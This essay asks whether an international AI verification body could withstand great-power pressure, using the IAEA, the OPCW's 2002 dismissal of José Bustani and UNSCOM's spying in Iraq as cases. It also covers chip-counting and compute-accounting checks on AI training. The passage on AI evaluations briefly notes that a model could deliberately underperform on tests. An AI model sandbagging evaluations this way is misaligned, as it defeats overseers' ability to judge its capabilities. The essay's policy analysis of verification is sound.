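# Can an International AI Verification Body Survive the Displeasure of a Great Power?

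## What a verification body does and how a state can put pressure on it

A verification body is an international organisation that checks whether states keep an agreement. One that sends people to inspect sites is usually called an inspectorate. The best-known examples are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. IAEA inspectors check that civilian nuclear material is not used in weapons, and OPCW inspectors check that states comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons.

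Some governments would like a body of this kind for artificial intelligence. The main reason, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), is that a state may refuse to hold back its own AI development if it cannot trust its rivals to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave it weaker. No such body existed in December 2026. Leaders and ministers from 21 countries had asked UN members in September to consider creating one (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026), and in late November UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking governments for a framework with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The UN had a forum for discussing AI, which first met that July (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China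 divide*), but the forum had no inspectors.

Any AI inspectorate would have to deal with great powers, which here means states that can damage an international body by acting alone, mainly the United States, China and Russia. Earlier inspectorates have lost funding, leaders, access and sometimes their legal existence after such a state came to dislike their work. An inspectorate's structure and daily work help explain how a state can do this much harm.

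### The parts of an inspectorate

The nuclear agency (IAEA) and the chemical weapons agency (OPCW) have the same basic structure. A conference of all members meets once a year and approves the budget. A smaller council meets more often and deals with accusations. A secretariat, the permanent staff that includes the inspectors, does the checking under a director-general. The IAEA's rules are in its Statute, in force since 1957 and reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The OPCW's rules are in *Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

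| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller council | Board of Governors: the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, the most advanced member of any region those ten leave out, and 22 elected members | Executive Council: 41 members elected by region for two years, with 16 seats going as a rule to the largest chemical industries |
| Council vote on an accusation | Simple majority of those voting | Two-thirds of all members, so 28 of 41 |
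| Who appoints the head | The Board, with the conference's approval | The conference, on the Council's recommendation |
| Head's term | Four years, no limit on reappointment | Four years, renewable once |
| Final vote on the budget | Two-thirds of those voting | Consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds of those voting |

The rules for allocating seats favor strong states. The outgoing IAEA Board designates the leaders in nuclear technology for seats on the next one, so a country with a large nuclear industry can expect to serve year after year. But each member has only one vote, and neither agency gives any member a veto. In September 2026, Russia and China opposed a Board resolution on Iran, which passed by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions (Al-Monitor, 2026). A great power that wants to stop an inspectorate therefore often has to use means other than voting.

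Both founding texts also forbid the head and the inspectors to seek or take instructions from any government, and every member promises not to try to influence them. Neither text sets a penalty for breaking that promise. The closest provision in the IAEA Statute is a general power to suspend the rights of a member that persistently violates its rules. Suspension requires a recommendation from the Board and then a two-thirds vote of the conference.

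### From declaration to the Security Council

Verification starts with each state declaring what it holds and where. Inspectors later compare what they find with that declaration. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states submit declarations regularly, and inspectors then visit the declared military and industrial sites to check the declarations' accuracy, according to the *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing from the World Federation of United Nations Associations (WFUNA). These inspections are routine and do not imply suspicion.

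On such visits, the IAEA's inspectors have the right on paper to go to any relevant place at any time, see the data and talk to anyone whose job involves the material. The state may send its own officials along, provided they do not slow the inspectors down. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges only states without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's checks, known as safeguards (Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, VCDNP, 2022). The United States, Russia and China all have nuclear weapons, so the IAEA spends most of its effort on other countries. An AI inspectorate, by contrast, would mainly have to inspect the states with the most advanced AI.

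A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection prompted by one member's accusation against another. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* has the fullest procedure for it. States should first try to clear up a doubt by asking the suspected state, which then has ten days to answer. But any member can demand an inspection of any place on another member's territory without waiting for this step. The request goes to both the Council and the director-general at the same time. The director-general checks that the request is in order, picks a team, and tells the accused state at least 12 hours before the team arrives.

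The Council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours of receiving the request, three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. A great power that wanted to block an inspection of its own territory would need 31 other governments to vote against the inspection, which is much harder than finding enough allies to withhold approval if inspections required it. The accused state must give access to the site, but it may shield sensitive installations unrelated to chemical weapons and propose other ways of showing that it has complied.

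Inspectors often take samples away for analysis, so that the inspected state does not control the testing. The OPCW has a network of designated laboratories for environmental and biomedical samples, and WFUNA notes that these laboratories must take part in proficiency tests to keep their status.

After a challenge inspection, the team reports the facts it found and how much access and cooperation it got. The director-general must promptly send this report to every member state, so the Council receives it at the same time as everyone else and cannot weaken it first. At the IAEA, by contrast, inspectors report a violation to the director-general, who passes it to the Board, and the Board decides whether the state is in non-compliance.

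If the Board finds non-compliance, it must report the case to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. VCDNP counted only six cases of non-compliance up to 2022. The Statute sets no deadline for the report. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 (The Express Tribune, 2026) but did not send the case to the Security Council until September 2026, about fifteen months later. The OPCW's Council has more discretion. It can ask a state to correct the problem, inform the other members, or recommend measures to the conference, and it takes especially grave and urgent cases to the United Nations.

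Inspectorates have little power to punish states. The IAEA can cut off its own technical help, ask for materials back and suspend membership rights. Only the Security Council can order sanctions or military action that bind every state, and each of its five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) has a veto, the power to block a decision alone. So a case against a permanent member, or against a state it protects, can be referred to the Council and blocked there. Other governments may still act on the inspectorate's published finding by themselves if they believe it.

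### What an AI inspectorate would check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines three things that states might want to verify: where AI chips are, whether known chips are carrying out a forbidden training run, and whether tests of a model are authentic. A training run is the process of producing an AI model on a large group of chips, often over weeks or months. The first two checks depend on compute, which can mean either the chips or the number of operations they perform. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the run that produced Grok 4, then the largest known, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Finishing that run in 100 days would take about 58,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second. That many chips would fill a large building, which inspectors could visit to count them. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that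 inspectors could start counting right away, but that chips able to prove their own location by attestation (a tamper-resistant record produced by the hardware) were at least two years off. Millions of AI chips were already in circulation with no central register, though fewer than 20 plants made the most advanced ones.

Inspectors who know where the chips are must still find out what they are being used for. One method is compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of its jobs, inspectors confirm enough of them, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip time is too short for a forbidden run. Chips often repeat operations to save memory, so an operator could declare a run of 10²⁵ operations when the hardware really did one and a half times as many, and a cheat might hide other work in the gap. Baker and colleagues consider only jobs that take thousands of high-end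 chips several months, and they start from a framework that the IAEA uses. The verifier has to establish that declared uses are honest and within the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses in either known or hidden data centres. A state that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check, so even excellent chip counting achieves little if nobody can find a secret site.

Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it would help someone build a biological weapon. An inspector would need to know that the model under test is the same one the developer trained or released. The developer would also need to keep its model secret, and the inspector its test questions. Scher and Thiergart regard these as fairly narrow engineering problems, though existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined state. They worry more about whether the tests measure the right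 thing. A developer could make a model underperform on purpose, or the model could do so itself. An inspectorate could therefore defend a report of 40,000 chips in a hall much more easily than a report that a model is dangerous.

### Six places to press

A state that dislikes an inspectorate's work can target its funding, its director, its staff, its mandate, its access to sites, or the reputation of its findings.

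The IAEA and the OPCW get most of their money from assessed contributions, the dues that each member must pay. Both base these on the UN's scale, which charges rich countries the most. The penalty for not paying is mild. A government loses its vote once it owes as much as its dues for the previous two years, and even then the other members can let it keep voting if they accept that it could not help falling behind. A large contributor can therefore cause a large budget shortfall immediately and keep its vote for most of two years. In the IAEA, a little over a third of those voting can also block a budget increase. The agency may also accept voluntary gifts, which a donor can stop giving.

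The head of a verification body matters because he or she controls much of the procedure. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the director-general screens a request for a challenge inspection, chooses the team, issues its instructions and sends out the report. Every four years, a state can try to remove a head it dislikes by opposing reappointment, although an OPCW head in a second term cannot be reappointed and so has less to fear. Neither the IAEA Statute nor Article VIII of the Convention has a clause on dismissing the head before the term ends. This leaves open what the grounds would be, how many votes it would take and whether the head would get a hearing, so the lack of a clause may protect the head less than it appears to.

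The OPCW may hire only citizens of its member states, and a government can put pressure on its own nationals through their passports, their families and the careers they will return to, in ways that are hard to detect under any treaty. It can also make work difficult for foreign inspectors by delaying their visas, watching or threatening them, or objecting to particular names. The IAEA's Statute gives some basis for such objections, because it requires the agency to consult a country before choosing the inspectors to send there.

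A mandate is the legal authority to do a given task. The mandates of the IAEA and the OPCW come from treaties with no end date, and changing the IAEA's Statute takes two-thirds of the votes in the conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members. These mandates are about as secure as international law can make them. Other inspectorates have worked under Security Council resolutions that expire on a fixed day, so a single veto of renewal can end them. A state can also leave the IAEA by giving written notice, though it still owes its dues for that year and must meet any obligations from agency projects it has joined.

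Refusing access is the form of pressure for which a state needs the least help from others, because no inspectorate can force its way into a site. The chemical treaty partly addresses this by requiring the inspection team to report how much access it got, which puts a refusal on the record. Baker and colleagues would go further and presume that a party that refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation, as they say nuclear inspectors can. Refusal would probably be a bigger problem for an AI body, at least at first. Scher and Thiergart's hope for early AI verification depends on inspectors entering data centres and reading code to make up for technology that is not ready, and a nervous government would refuse both.

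Finally, a state that cannot prevent a finding can try to stop people believing it. The chemical treaty gives it a way to do this, because after a challenge inspection the director-general sends all members the comments of the accused state and of any other member that submits some. A great power can do more than most states because it has national technical means, which are its own satellites, sensors and intelligence services. It can publish rival evidence or withhold evidence that would have supported the inspectors. Disputes are likely to be sharpest over attribution, a finding that names who was responsible. In AI, Baker and colleagues point out, inspectors may also have to work out whether a company broke the rules on its own or with its government's support.

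These six forms of pressure are not equally easy to use. A state needs other countries' votes to oust the body's head or cut its budget in the conference, but it can withhold dues, deny access or call a report biased on its own. Strong voting rules alone would therefore still leave a determined great power with those three options.

### What it means to survive

A body under this kind of pressure can survive in one sense and fail in another. It can lose its legal existence, as the UN panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea did in 2024, when Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate. It can also continue to exist but be unable to do its job. In September 2026 the IAEA still had its Board, staff and budget, but its inspectors had been shut out of key Iranian nuclear sites since Israel and the United States attacked the country, as Gauquelin and Zappei reported in *IAEA board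 refers Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Finally, a body can lose its credibility if governments stop believing its findings. After the Board voted that month to refer Iran to the Security Council, Iran's mission to the agency dismissed the resolution as "political", The Express Tribune reported. Such a complaint from the accused is routine and does an inspectorate little harm, but it becomes serious when governments with no stake in the case start to repeat it.

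## The removal of the chemical weapons chief in 2002

In April 2002 the OPCW's member states dismissed their director-general, José Bustani, three years before his term was due to end. Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, had led the organisation since the treaty came into force in 1997. The United States had asked for his removal. Fifteen months later an international tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful, but by then his successor had been in office for almost a year.

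### Re-election and a shortage of money

Until 2002 Bustani seemed to be on good terms with Washington. In May 2000 the conference of member states renewed his appointment by acclamation, a year early, for a second term ending in May 2005. According to the OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (2002), a set of letters and rebuttals that Bustani issued in his own defence, the early renewal was an American initiative. Colin Powell, the new US secretary of state, wrote to him in February 2001 to praise the OPCW's work, and that May the American representative publicly thanked him for his "tireless work". The OPCW's lawyers later said that some members already had doubts about his management in 2000 and renewed him only because there was no other candidate.

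By 2001 the OPCW was running out of money. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined the causes in *Chemical Weapons* (2002). The OPCW is funded mainly by members' dues and by refunds from states that possess chemical weapons, which must repay the cost of inspections at their weapons facilities. Its budgets assumed that both would arrive in full. But 30 members owed nearly $1 million in old dues, and the possessor states destroyed their weapons more slowly than planned, which left fewer inspections to bill for. These states also paid their bills late, sometimes by several years. From 1997 to June 2002 the OPCW collected $13.5 million of the roughly $26 million in refunds it had budgeted for. Staff costs also rose faster than the budgets allowed. The OPCW overspent by $2.8 million in 2000 and expected a budget gap of up to $5.2 million in 2002.

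The shortage led to far fewer inspections. Inspectors carried out 200 of the 293 inspections planned for 2001. When money is short, the OPCW first cuts visits to commercial chemical plants, because it is not reimbursed for them. It made only 75 of the 132 such visits planned for that year. In 2002 the State Department's spokesman, Richard Boucher, said that the OPCW was carrying out only 55 percent of the year's planned inspections (Brugger, 2002, *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative*). By late June inspectors had done 90 of the 264 planned.

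Washington blamed Bustani for this, and GAO's findings partly support the charge. The OPCW's outside auditor and its financial advisers had been asking for more realistic budgets since 1998, and the secretariat had not fully acted on their advice. But the United States owed $1.4 million of the roughly $2 million in overdue refunds. Bustani also complained that one member had set the 2002 budget ceiling and told the others to accept it "as a cold fact". He said the secretariat had estimated its 2002 salaries correctly, but a few governments then insisted on changing the assumptions to lower the total. If he was right, those governments caused part of the underestimate that GAO later found.

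The OPCW's financial rules made late payments more damaging. Money that arrived after the year ended could not fund that year's work and went back to the members as a surplus. In 2001 the OPCW was owed 59.6 million euros but could spend only 56 million. Bustani argued that the missing 3.6 million, paid on time, would have rescued the whole inspection programme.

### A private request, then two votes

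The United States first tried to get Bustani to leave quietly. In January 2002 its diplomats asked Brazil to recall him. Brazil replied that it was satisfied with his work and had no say in his future. On 18 February an American diplomat told two of Bustani's staff that he should leave within 30 days to avoid damage to his reputation. Ten days later the United States asked him directly to leave, and he refused. He said both approaches broke the treaty's rules on his independence.

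In March 2002 John Bolton, the US under-secretary of state who led the campaign to remove Bustani, went to The Hague to see him. Bolton recalled offering "a gracious and dignified exit" if Bustani went voluntarily, while Bustani recalled being given 24 hours to resign. Both accounts appear in the Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq* (2013).

The United States then put a motion of no confidence to the OPCW's Executive Council, calling on Bustani to say that he would resign by the end of March. The organisation's own legal adviser told the Council that nobody could remove a director-general in mid-term. In his opinion, included in a second OPCW *Note by the Director-General* (2002), he pointed out that the treaty provides for appointment and renewal but not for ending an appointment early. If members had wanted a new head, they could have declined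 to renew Bustani in 2000.

The motion failed, with 17 votes in favour, 5 against and 18 abstentions, according to the ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* (2003), which ruled in Bustani's favour. It needed two-thirds of all 41 Council members, so it fell 11 votes short. Some reports at the time got the result wrong, including Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002), an otherwise detailed chronology that has the motion passing.

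Washington turned to the conference of all members. Stanič (2004) notes in *Bustani v. Organisation For the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* that the conference needs two-thirds only of the members "present and voting". A country that abstains does not count as voting. Abstentions had helped Bustani in the Council, where they had the same effect as votes against the motion, but in the conference they would make it easier to remove him. On 2 April he wrote to foreign ministers, warning that any government that wanted to keep him would have to vote no.

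The United States needed the support of a third of the member states to call a special session, and got it. On 22 April the conference voted 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to end Bustani's appointment immediately. The OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002) lists how each country voted. Britain, Germany, Japan and India were among those in favour. Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia voted against, and France, South Africa and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained.

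The votes for removal were a large majority of those cast, but they came from only a third of the OPCW's 145 members, about half what the Council's rule would have required. The abstentions decided the result, since Bustani would have kept his job if 18 of the 43 governments that abstained had voted no. Two great powers, Russia and China, wanted him to stay, but neither had a veto in the conference.

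### The American dues

Threats to the OPCW's funding may explain some of those votes. The United States paid 22 percent of the budget, and Bustani wrote before the vote that it was threatening to withhold its contribution unless he left. An OPCW official told Brugger that the threats were implicit. In the Star-Advertiser article, diplomats recalled a direct threat, with a warning that Japan and several other countries would also withhold their contributions. The United States and Japan together paid almost half the budget, so Bustani thought the organisation could have collapsed.

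Bustani told the conference that the American contribution for the year was 12 million euros and that half had already arrived, leaving six million immediately at risk, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002). He asked the members whether that was too much to pay for the organisation's independence, or 10 to 12 million if other countries withheld their dues too. A group of three ambassadors estimated that ending his appointment would cost far less, about 217,000 euros.

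Governments that voted for removal did not publicly say they feared for the budget. Two days after the vote, the British minister Ben Bradshaw told Parliament that Bustani had lost the confidence of much of the Council and that Britain's overriding concern was the treaty's long-term effectiveness (Hansard 2002). That concern could have included fear of an American cut-off, since losing a fifth of the budget would also have made the treaty less effective. The United States paid the rest of its 2002 dues on 15 May, about three weeks after the vote (Tregonning 2002, in *CWC Report*), and this timing suggests that money was part of the pressure.

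Brazilian newspapers alleged that Washington had agreed to pay some countries' overdue contributions in return for their support. Several members that could not vote because of old debts reportedly paid them in the days or hours before the vote. The State Department denied the allegation, and Disarmament Diplomacy gives no evidence for it beyond the press reports.

### Mismanagement or independence

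Donald Mahley, the American representative, presented the official case against Bustani. In *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties*, Mahley (2002) accused him of destroying staff morale, treating the Council with disdain, proposing budgets that members would never accept and failing to keep spending within income. Mahley admitted that the financial trouble was "not solely" Bustani's doing. He said he would not go into much detail, and some delegations reportedly booed him for it. A State Department paper gave more detail, listing about 30 complaints. One was that Bustani had threatened "punitive" inspections of industrial sites in five countries that had complained to him. Others concerned his offers of OPCW help in Iraq and against chemical terrorism. An American official told Brugger that the last straw was Bustani's attempt to remove his deputy, John Gee of Australia.

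Mahley's most damaging evidence was an offer he said Bustani had made privately on 5 April. Bustani would give Gee's post to an American "freely chosen by the United States" if the United States helped make the special session unnecessary. On the same day, Bustani had sent the members a paper promising never to give special treatment to the largest contributors. Mahley said the deal would mean throwing Gee out, but according to the passage he read aloud, Gee's appointment was about to end anyway. Even so, offering a senior post to the country threatening him would have left Bustani in a weak position to lecture others about independence.

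Bustani said his real offence was treating all members equally, because he insisted that inspectors have the same access in every country, whatever it paid. American chemical plants caused particular friction. The United States had submitted its industry declaration three years late, so many of its sites were due for inspection in 2001. A 2005 Associated Press story in the Sun Journal quoted Bustani as having said in 2002 that Bolton wanted him to overlook some results from American inspections and hire certain Americans. Bustani answered the charge of punitive inspections by saying that he could not choose sites himself, that every plan needed four signatures, including his deputy's, and that the only change to the 2001 industry plan had reduced the number of inspections in the United States.

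He said Iraq was a second motive for his removal. He said Iraq and Libya had indicated in late 2001 that they wanted to join the chemical weapons treaty, and that his inspectors were preparing to visit Iraq in January 2002. Washington was then accusing Iraq of having chemical weapons, and the case for an invasion would have been weaker if OPCW inspectors had found none.

Bolton rejected Bustani's claim that Washington wanted him out because of its plans for Iraq, and said Bustani had come up with it only after the war began. But Bustani had made the claim by March 2002, a year before the invasion, when an unnamed State Department official told Reuters it was "silly". Washington's written complaints also accused him of seeking an inappropriate role in Iraq.

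The most useful witness is Avis Bohlen, a career diplomat who was Bolton's deputy in 2002. She told the Associated Press that Bolton did not come up with the idea of removing Bustani but took it up with enthusiasm, and that Bustani's initiative on Iraq was the "coup de grace". Bohlen had no obvious reason to help Bustani. She thought he should have consulted Washington before trying to enlist new members, and she said that others besides Bolton believed he had "stepped over some lines" on Iraq and other matters. Her account makes it likely that the management complaints were real and came first, and that Bolton then decided to remove Bustani because of his initiative on Iraq.

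Trevor Findlay, who ran VERTIC, a London research group on verification, criticised both sides at the time. He called the American campaign "ham fisted" and said the United States was partly to blame for the OPCW's condition because it had not paid its dues. He also thought the organisation's management and transparency left "a lot to be desired", and that Bustani's "unseemly struggle" to stay had done further damage.

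No independent inquiry examined the charges against Bustani before the vote. He had offered to submit to one, but the United States rejected the offer. GAO later tried to review the OPCW's overall management, but in May 2002 OPCW and State Department officials prevented it from meeting with most of the offices it wanted to see. It had to limit its review to the budget and could not assess the organisation's treatment of its staff, one of Washington's main complaints.

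### The tribunal's judgment

Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears disputes between international organisations and their employees. The OPCW first argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction because a director-general was not a member of staff. The OPCW's rules placed staff under the director-general's authority, so it argued that the term could not include him.

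The tribunal rejected this. Its own statute covers "officials", and the head of the secretariat was plainly the OPCW's most senior official. The OPCW had accepted the tribunal's authority over "staff", so the judges also had to decide whether he was staff. They found that he was, because he received benefits under the same rules as his senior colleagues and because the treaty groups him with "the inspectors and the other members of the staff" when it forbids them to take instructions from governments.

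The OPCW pointed out that UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, had added a clause to its head's contract in 1999 giving the tribunal jurisdiction, and that Bustani's contract had no such clause. The judges replied that UNESCO had cleared up a possible doubt, and that this did not take away the right of other heads to sue. They also excused Bustani from the internal appeal that staff must normally make first. He would have had to appeal to a board set up under his own authority, and his successor would have made the final decision.

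The OPCW next objected that staff could challenge only administrative decisions, and that the conference's decision was political. It cited an earlier case in which the tribunal had refused to review a resolution of the International Telecommunication Union's legislative conference. The judges said this case was different because ending one official's appointment early is an administrative decision, even if the reasons are political. Such a decision can be reviewed even if the organisation's highest body made it. Otherwise an organisation could escape its contracts by having its members vote to break them.

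The judges agreed with the OPCW that the members had called the special session correctly and that the conference had broad powers over the secretariat. But they called the reasons given for the dismissal "extremely vague". The United States had made more specific charges, and the judges assumed that the majority agreed with those charges, but the decision that the conference adopted mentioned only a "lack of confidence" in Bustani.

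The tribunal's main argument was that the head of an international organisation is appointed for a fixed term partly so that governments cannot control him by threatening his job. If the members could dismiss him whenever they liked, the term would give him no protection. The tribunal called such unlimited discretion an "unacceptable violation" of the principles on which international organisations work. The United States had taken the opposite position. The day after the vote, Mahley (2002) told the conference in *Statement by Ambassador Donald A. Mahley* that a director-general is appointed by the member states and "serves at their pleasure".

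The tribunal left open the possibility of dismissing an organisation's head in exceptional cases of grave misconduct, but only if the accused could mount a real defence before an independent and impartial body. Bustani had replied to the charges, but the governments that heard him also decided whether to dismiss him. The judges did not say who should sit on the independent body or exactly what would count as grave misconduct.

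The judges set the dismissal aside and ordered the OPCW to pay Bustani his salary and allowances up to 12 May 2005, minus what it had paid him when he left. They also awarded him 5,000 euros in costs and 50,000 euros in moral damages. He had asked for a million in moral damages, which he meant to donate to the OPCW's technical assistance for developing countries. He had not asked for his job back, so the ruling did not affect his successor. A legal commentary, *Casenote*, notes that the judges treated him as far as possible as an ordinary employee and gave less attention to the head's role in the organisation's constitution. An employee's remedy could not restore the independence of the office during the months when that independence mattered.

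The tribunal also did not rule on Bustani's argument that the conference had misused its authority by giving in to American financial threats, because it had already found the dismissal unlawful on other grounds. It did write that the conference had "felt bound" to act at the "insistent request" of the United States.

The member states were slow to accept the damages. In October 2003 the conference told the OPCW's lawyers to seek a settlement with Bustani and reserved the right to ask the tribunal to reconsider the damages if the talks failed, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Eighth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2003). Brazil said that international law required immediate payment. The United States replied that it would be premature to pay before trying to reduce the damages, according to an American cable published in Scoop's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*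 (2003).

The members had already set the terms for Bustani's successor. The OPCW's *Terms of Appointment of the Director-General* (2002) allow the head to resign on six months' notice but include no procedure for removing them. In November 2025 the OPCW appointed its next head, Sabrina Dallafior Matter, on those terms, as adjusted over the years (OPCW, 2025).

### The OPCW after Bustani

The OPCW's legal existence was never seriously in danger, because its treaty has no end date and nobody proposed to abolish the organisation. Bankruptcy was a more realistic threat, and Tregonning writes that the OPCW might at one stage have lacked the money to keep operating. After the removal, the United States paid its remaining dues and almost half of what it owed for weapons inspections. It donated a further $2 million in December, according to the Acronym Institute.

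Finding a new head took three months. The Latin American countries at first declined to nominate a candidate. Argentina then nominated Rogelio Pfirter, the other three nominating countries withdrew their candidates, and the conference appointed him by acclamation on 25 July. Gee, who had run the OPCW in the meantime, still described its finances to Gordon as "precarious" in August (*New OPCW Head Appointed*, 2002).

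Bustani had predicted before the vote that his departure would not bring in much more money. He said that the OPCW needed an increase of more than 20 percent for 2003 but that the main contributors would refuse anything above 10 percent. The members agreed to pay 9.9 percent more and left 33 posts empty, which supports his claim that his management was not the only cause of the shortage. But the smaller increase did not cripple the organisation as he had feared it would, and the budget for 2004 rose by another 6.7 percent, to 73 million euros.

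Inspections recovered quickly. The members approved 132 industry inspections for 2003, the same number as in 2001, when inspectors had managed only 75. This time the secretariat saved enough money to propose 150. Germany blocked the increase because it did not want the secretariat to exceed its agreed programme, but by October it emerged that inspectors had done six more than approved. By the end of 2002, all four countries with declared stockpiles were also destroying them on a large scale for the first time, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

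The 2003 inspection programme nearly doubled visits to general chemical plants, from 32 to 60, and cut visits to sites handling the chemicals on the treaty's control lists. Several governments objected that this changed the treaty's priorities, while the United States wanted even more emphasis on general plants in later years. The change had a good technical reason, because some of these plants might be able to make warfare agents and they had faced less than a 1 percent chance of inspection. The shift therefore does not prove that Washington had taken control of the secretariat.

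Credibility is harder to judge. After the vote, Iran said that members had lost confidence in the director-general's independence. Yet states kept joining, about one a month in the year to October 2003, and the members went back to deciding by consensus. In 2013 the OPCW won the Nobel Peace Prize while its inspectors were cataloguing Syria's chemical weapons. Governments were clearly still willing to rely on its work.

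But the United States wanted the inspectors in Syria in 2013, so that mission does not show that the OPCW could still defy Washington. The plan to inspect Iraq was a better test, and no inspection took place. In October 2003, after the invasion, Iraq still had not joined the treaty and attended the OPCW's conference only as an observer.

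## The United Nations inspectors in Iraq, 1991 to 2003

Iraq had already spent seven years under UN inspection when Bustani tried to bring it into the chemical weapons treaty. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) worked there from 1991 to 1998 and oversaw the destruction of large stocks of banned weapons, but it lost much of its standing when newspapers reported that American intelligence had used its inspections to spy. Its successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), was more independent. It had been inspecting for less than four months when the United States and Britain invaded in March 2003 to remove weapons that turned out not to exist.

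### An inspectorate built on loans

The Security Council created UNSCOM in April 1991 under Resolution 687, which set the terms for ending the Gulf War. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and all missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. In return, the ban on Iraqi oil sales would end once the Council decided that Iraq had disarmed. The IAEA handled the nuclear part of the work, with UNSCOM's help. UNSCOM's first executive chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, reported directly to the Council and not to the UN Secretary-General. *Iraq Disarmed* (Ekéus, 2023) describes this arrangement as unique in UN history.

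UNSCOM had very strong formal rights. According to the United Nations, Iraq agreed in May 1991 to let inspectors go anywhere without notice, copy any record, photograph sites from the air and take samples out of the country. But Iraq often resisted. That year, Iraqi personnel trapped an inspection team in a car park after it found documents about the weapons programmes.

UNSCOM sent out more than 250 inspection missions by the end of 1998. Iraq had declared almost all the weapons destroyed in those years, and most of the destruction took place before 1994. UNSCOM's main discovery, in 1995, was a biological weapons programme that Iraq had denied having. The next year it supervised the destruction of Al-Hakam, the main plant, according to the chronology in the United Nations' *UNSCOM*. UNSCOM used about 150 cameras to monitor equipment that could serve both civilian and military purposes, according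 to the Arms Control Association's *Leaving Behind the UNSCOM Legacy in Iraq*. In his last report, in April 1997, Ekéus told the Council that "not much is unknown" about the banned weapons capabilities Iraq had kept (Responsible Statecraft's *This diplomat tried to tell us Saddam didn't have WMD* (2023)).

UNSCOM received no money from UN members' dues. Iraq was supposed to pay UNSCOM's costs eventually, but at first the money came from frozen Iraqi assets and voluntary contributions. Regular funding began only after December 1996, when Iraq started selling limited amounts of oil under the UN's oil-for-food programme. UNSCOM spent about $25 million to $30 million a year in cash, and governments lent it aircraft, equipment and experts worth about twice as much. Governments could therefore take back roughly two-thirds of its resources.

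Governments also paid the salaries of the people they lent. UNSCOM needed weapons specialists and surveillance equipment quickly, and these were mostly in armies and intelligence services. *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (Crossette, 1999) quotes Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, as saying, "The Red Cross doesn't have chemical weapons experts." UNSCOM had no means of vetting the experts it borrowed.

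Several countries took advantage of this. Russia sent a senior KGB officer, according to TIME's *Bugging Saddam* (1999), and UNSCOM officials told Crossette that in the early days someone, apparently Russians, had warned Iraq about upcoming inspections. But the United States had the most opportunity, because UNSCOM relied on it more than on any other country. Ekéus commanded the U-2 spy plane that photographed Iraq for UNSCOM, for example, but the plane flew from an American base in Saudi Arabia.

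### Eavesdropping through the inspections

In 1995 Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, defected to Jordan and described how Iraq hid its weapons. The units that moved the weapons around the country also guarded Saddam, so listening to those units could help a foreign government find him as well as help UNSCOM find weapons.

UNSCOM decided to eavesdrop anyway. Scott Ritter, an inspector and former US Marine, obtained radio scanners from Israel, and in 1996 Ekéus approved what he called "special collection missions". Inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq and sent the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. A Washington Post article of 8 January 1999, which Klevnas reposted in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, describes the system. The decoding took too long for inspectors to act on any single message, but they learned how Iraq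 hid things.

The strongest evidence of trouble is a memo that Ekéus gave the CIA's director in September 1996. Gellman reported in *UNSCOM colluded with US* that Ekéus complained UNSCOM had been "denied access to the data collected by these missions". The complaint came from UNSCOM's own head, while many of the later accounts came from anonymous officials. It also suggests that American agencies were already withholding results eighteen months before the United States took over the operation.

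That takeover came in March 1998, under Ekéus's successor, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler. According to TIME, American military intelligence agents entered Iraq as UNSCOM staff and planted automatic listening devices that sent recordings by satellite to the National Security Agency in Maryland. Washington let only Butler and Duelfer see the results, and it withheld whatever it considered irrelevant to UNSCOM's work. A filter could not have limited the devices to messages about weapons, because messages about Saddam's safety used the same coded frequencies.

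American officials said the new system protected the inspectors, who would have been in danger if the Iraqis had caught them with scanners. In *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999), Ritter said the Americans had "bullied their way in" and had not given UNSCOM a single briefing by the time he resigned in August. Butler said it was "completely false" that he had handed the operation to the Americans. UNSCOM could not check whether it was getting everything relevant, and its officials became so suspicious that Washington arranged for them to see the raw material.

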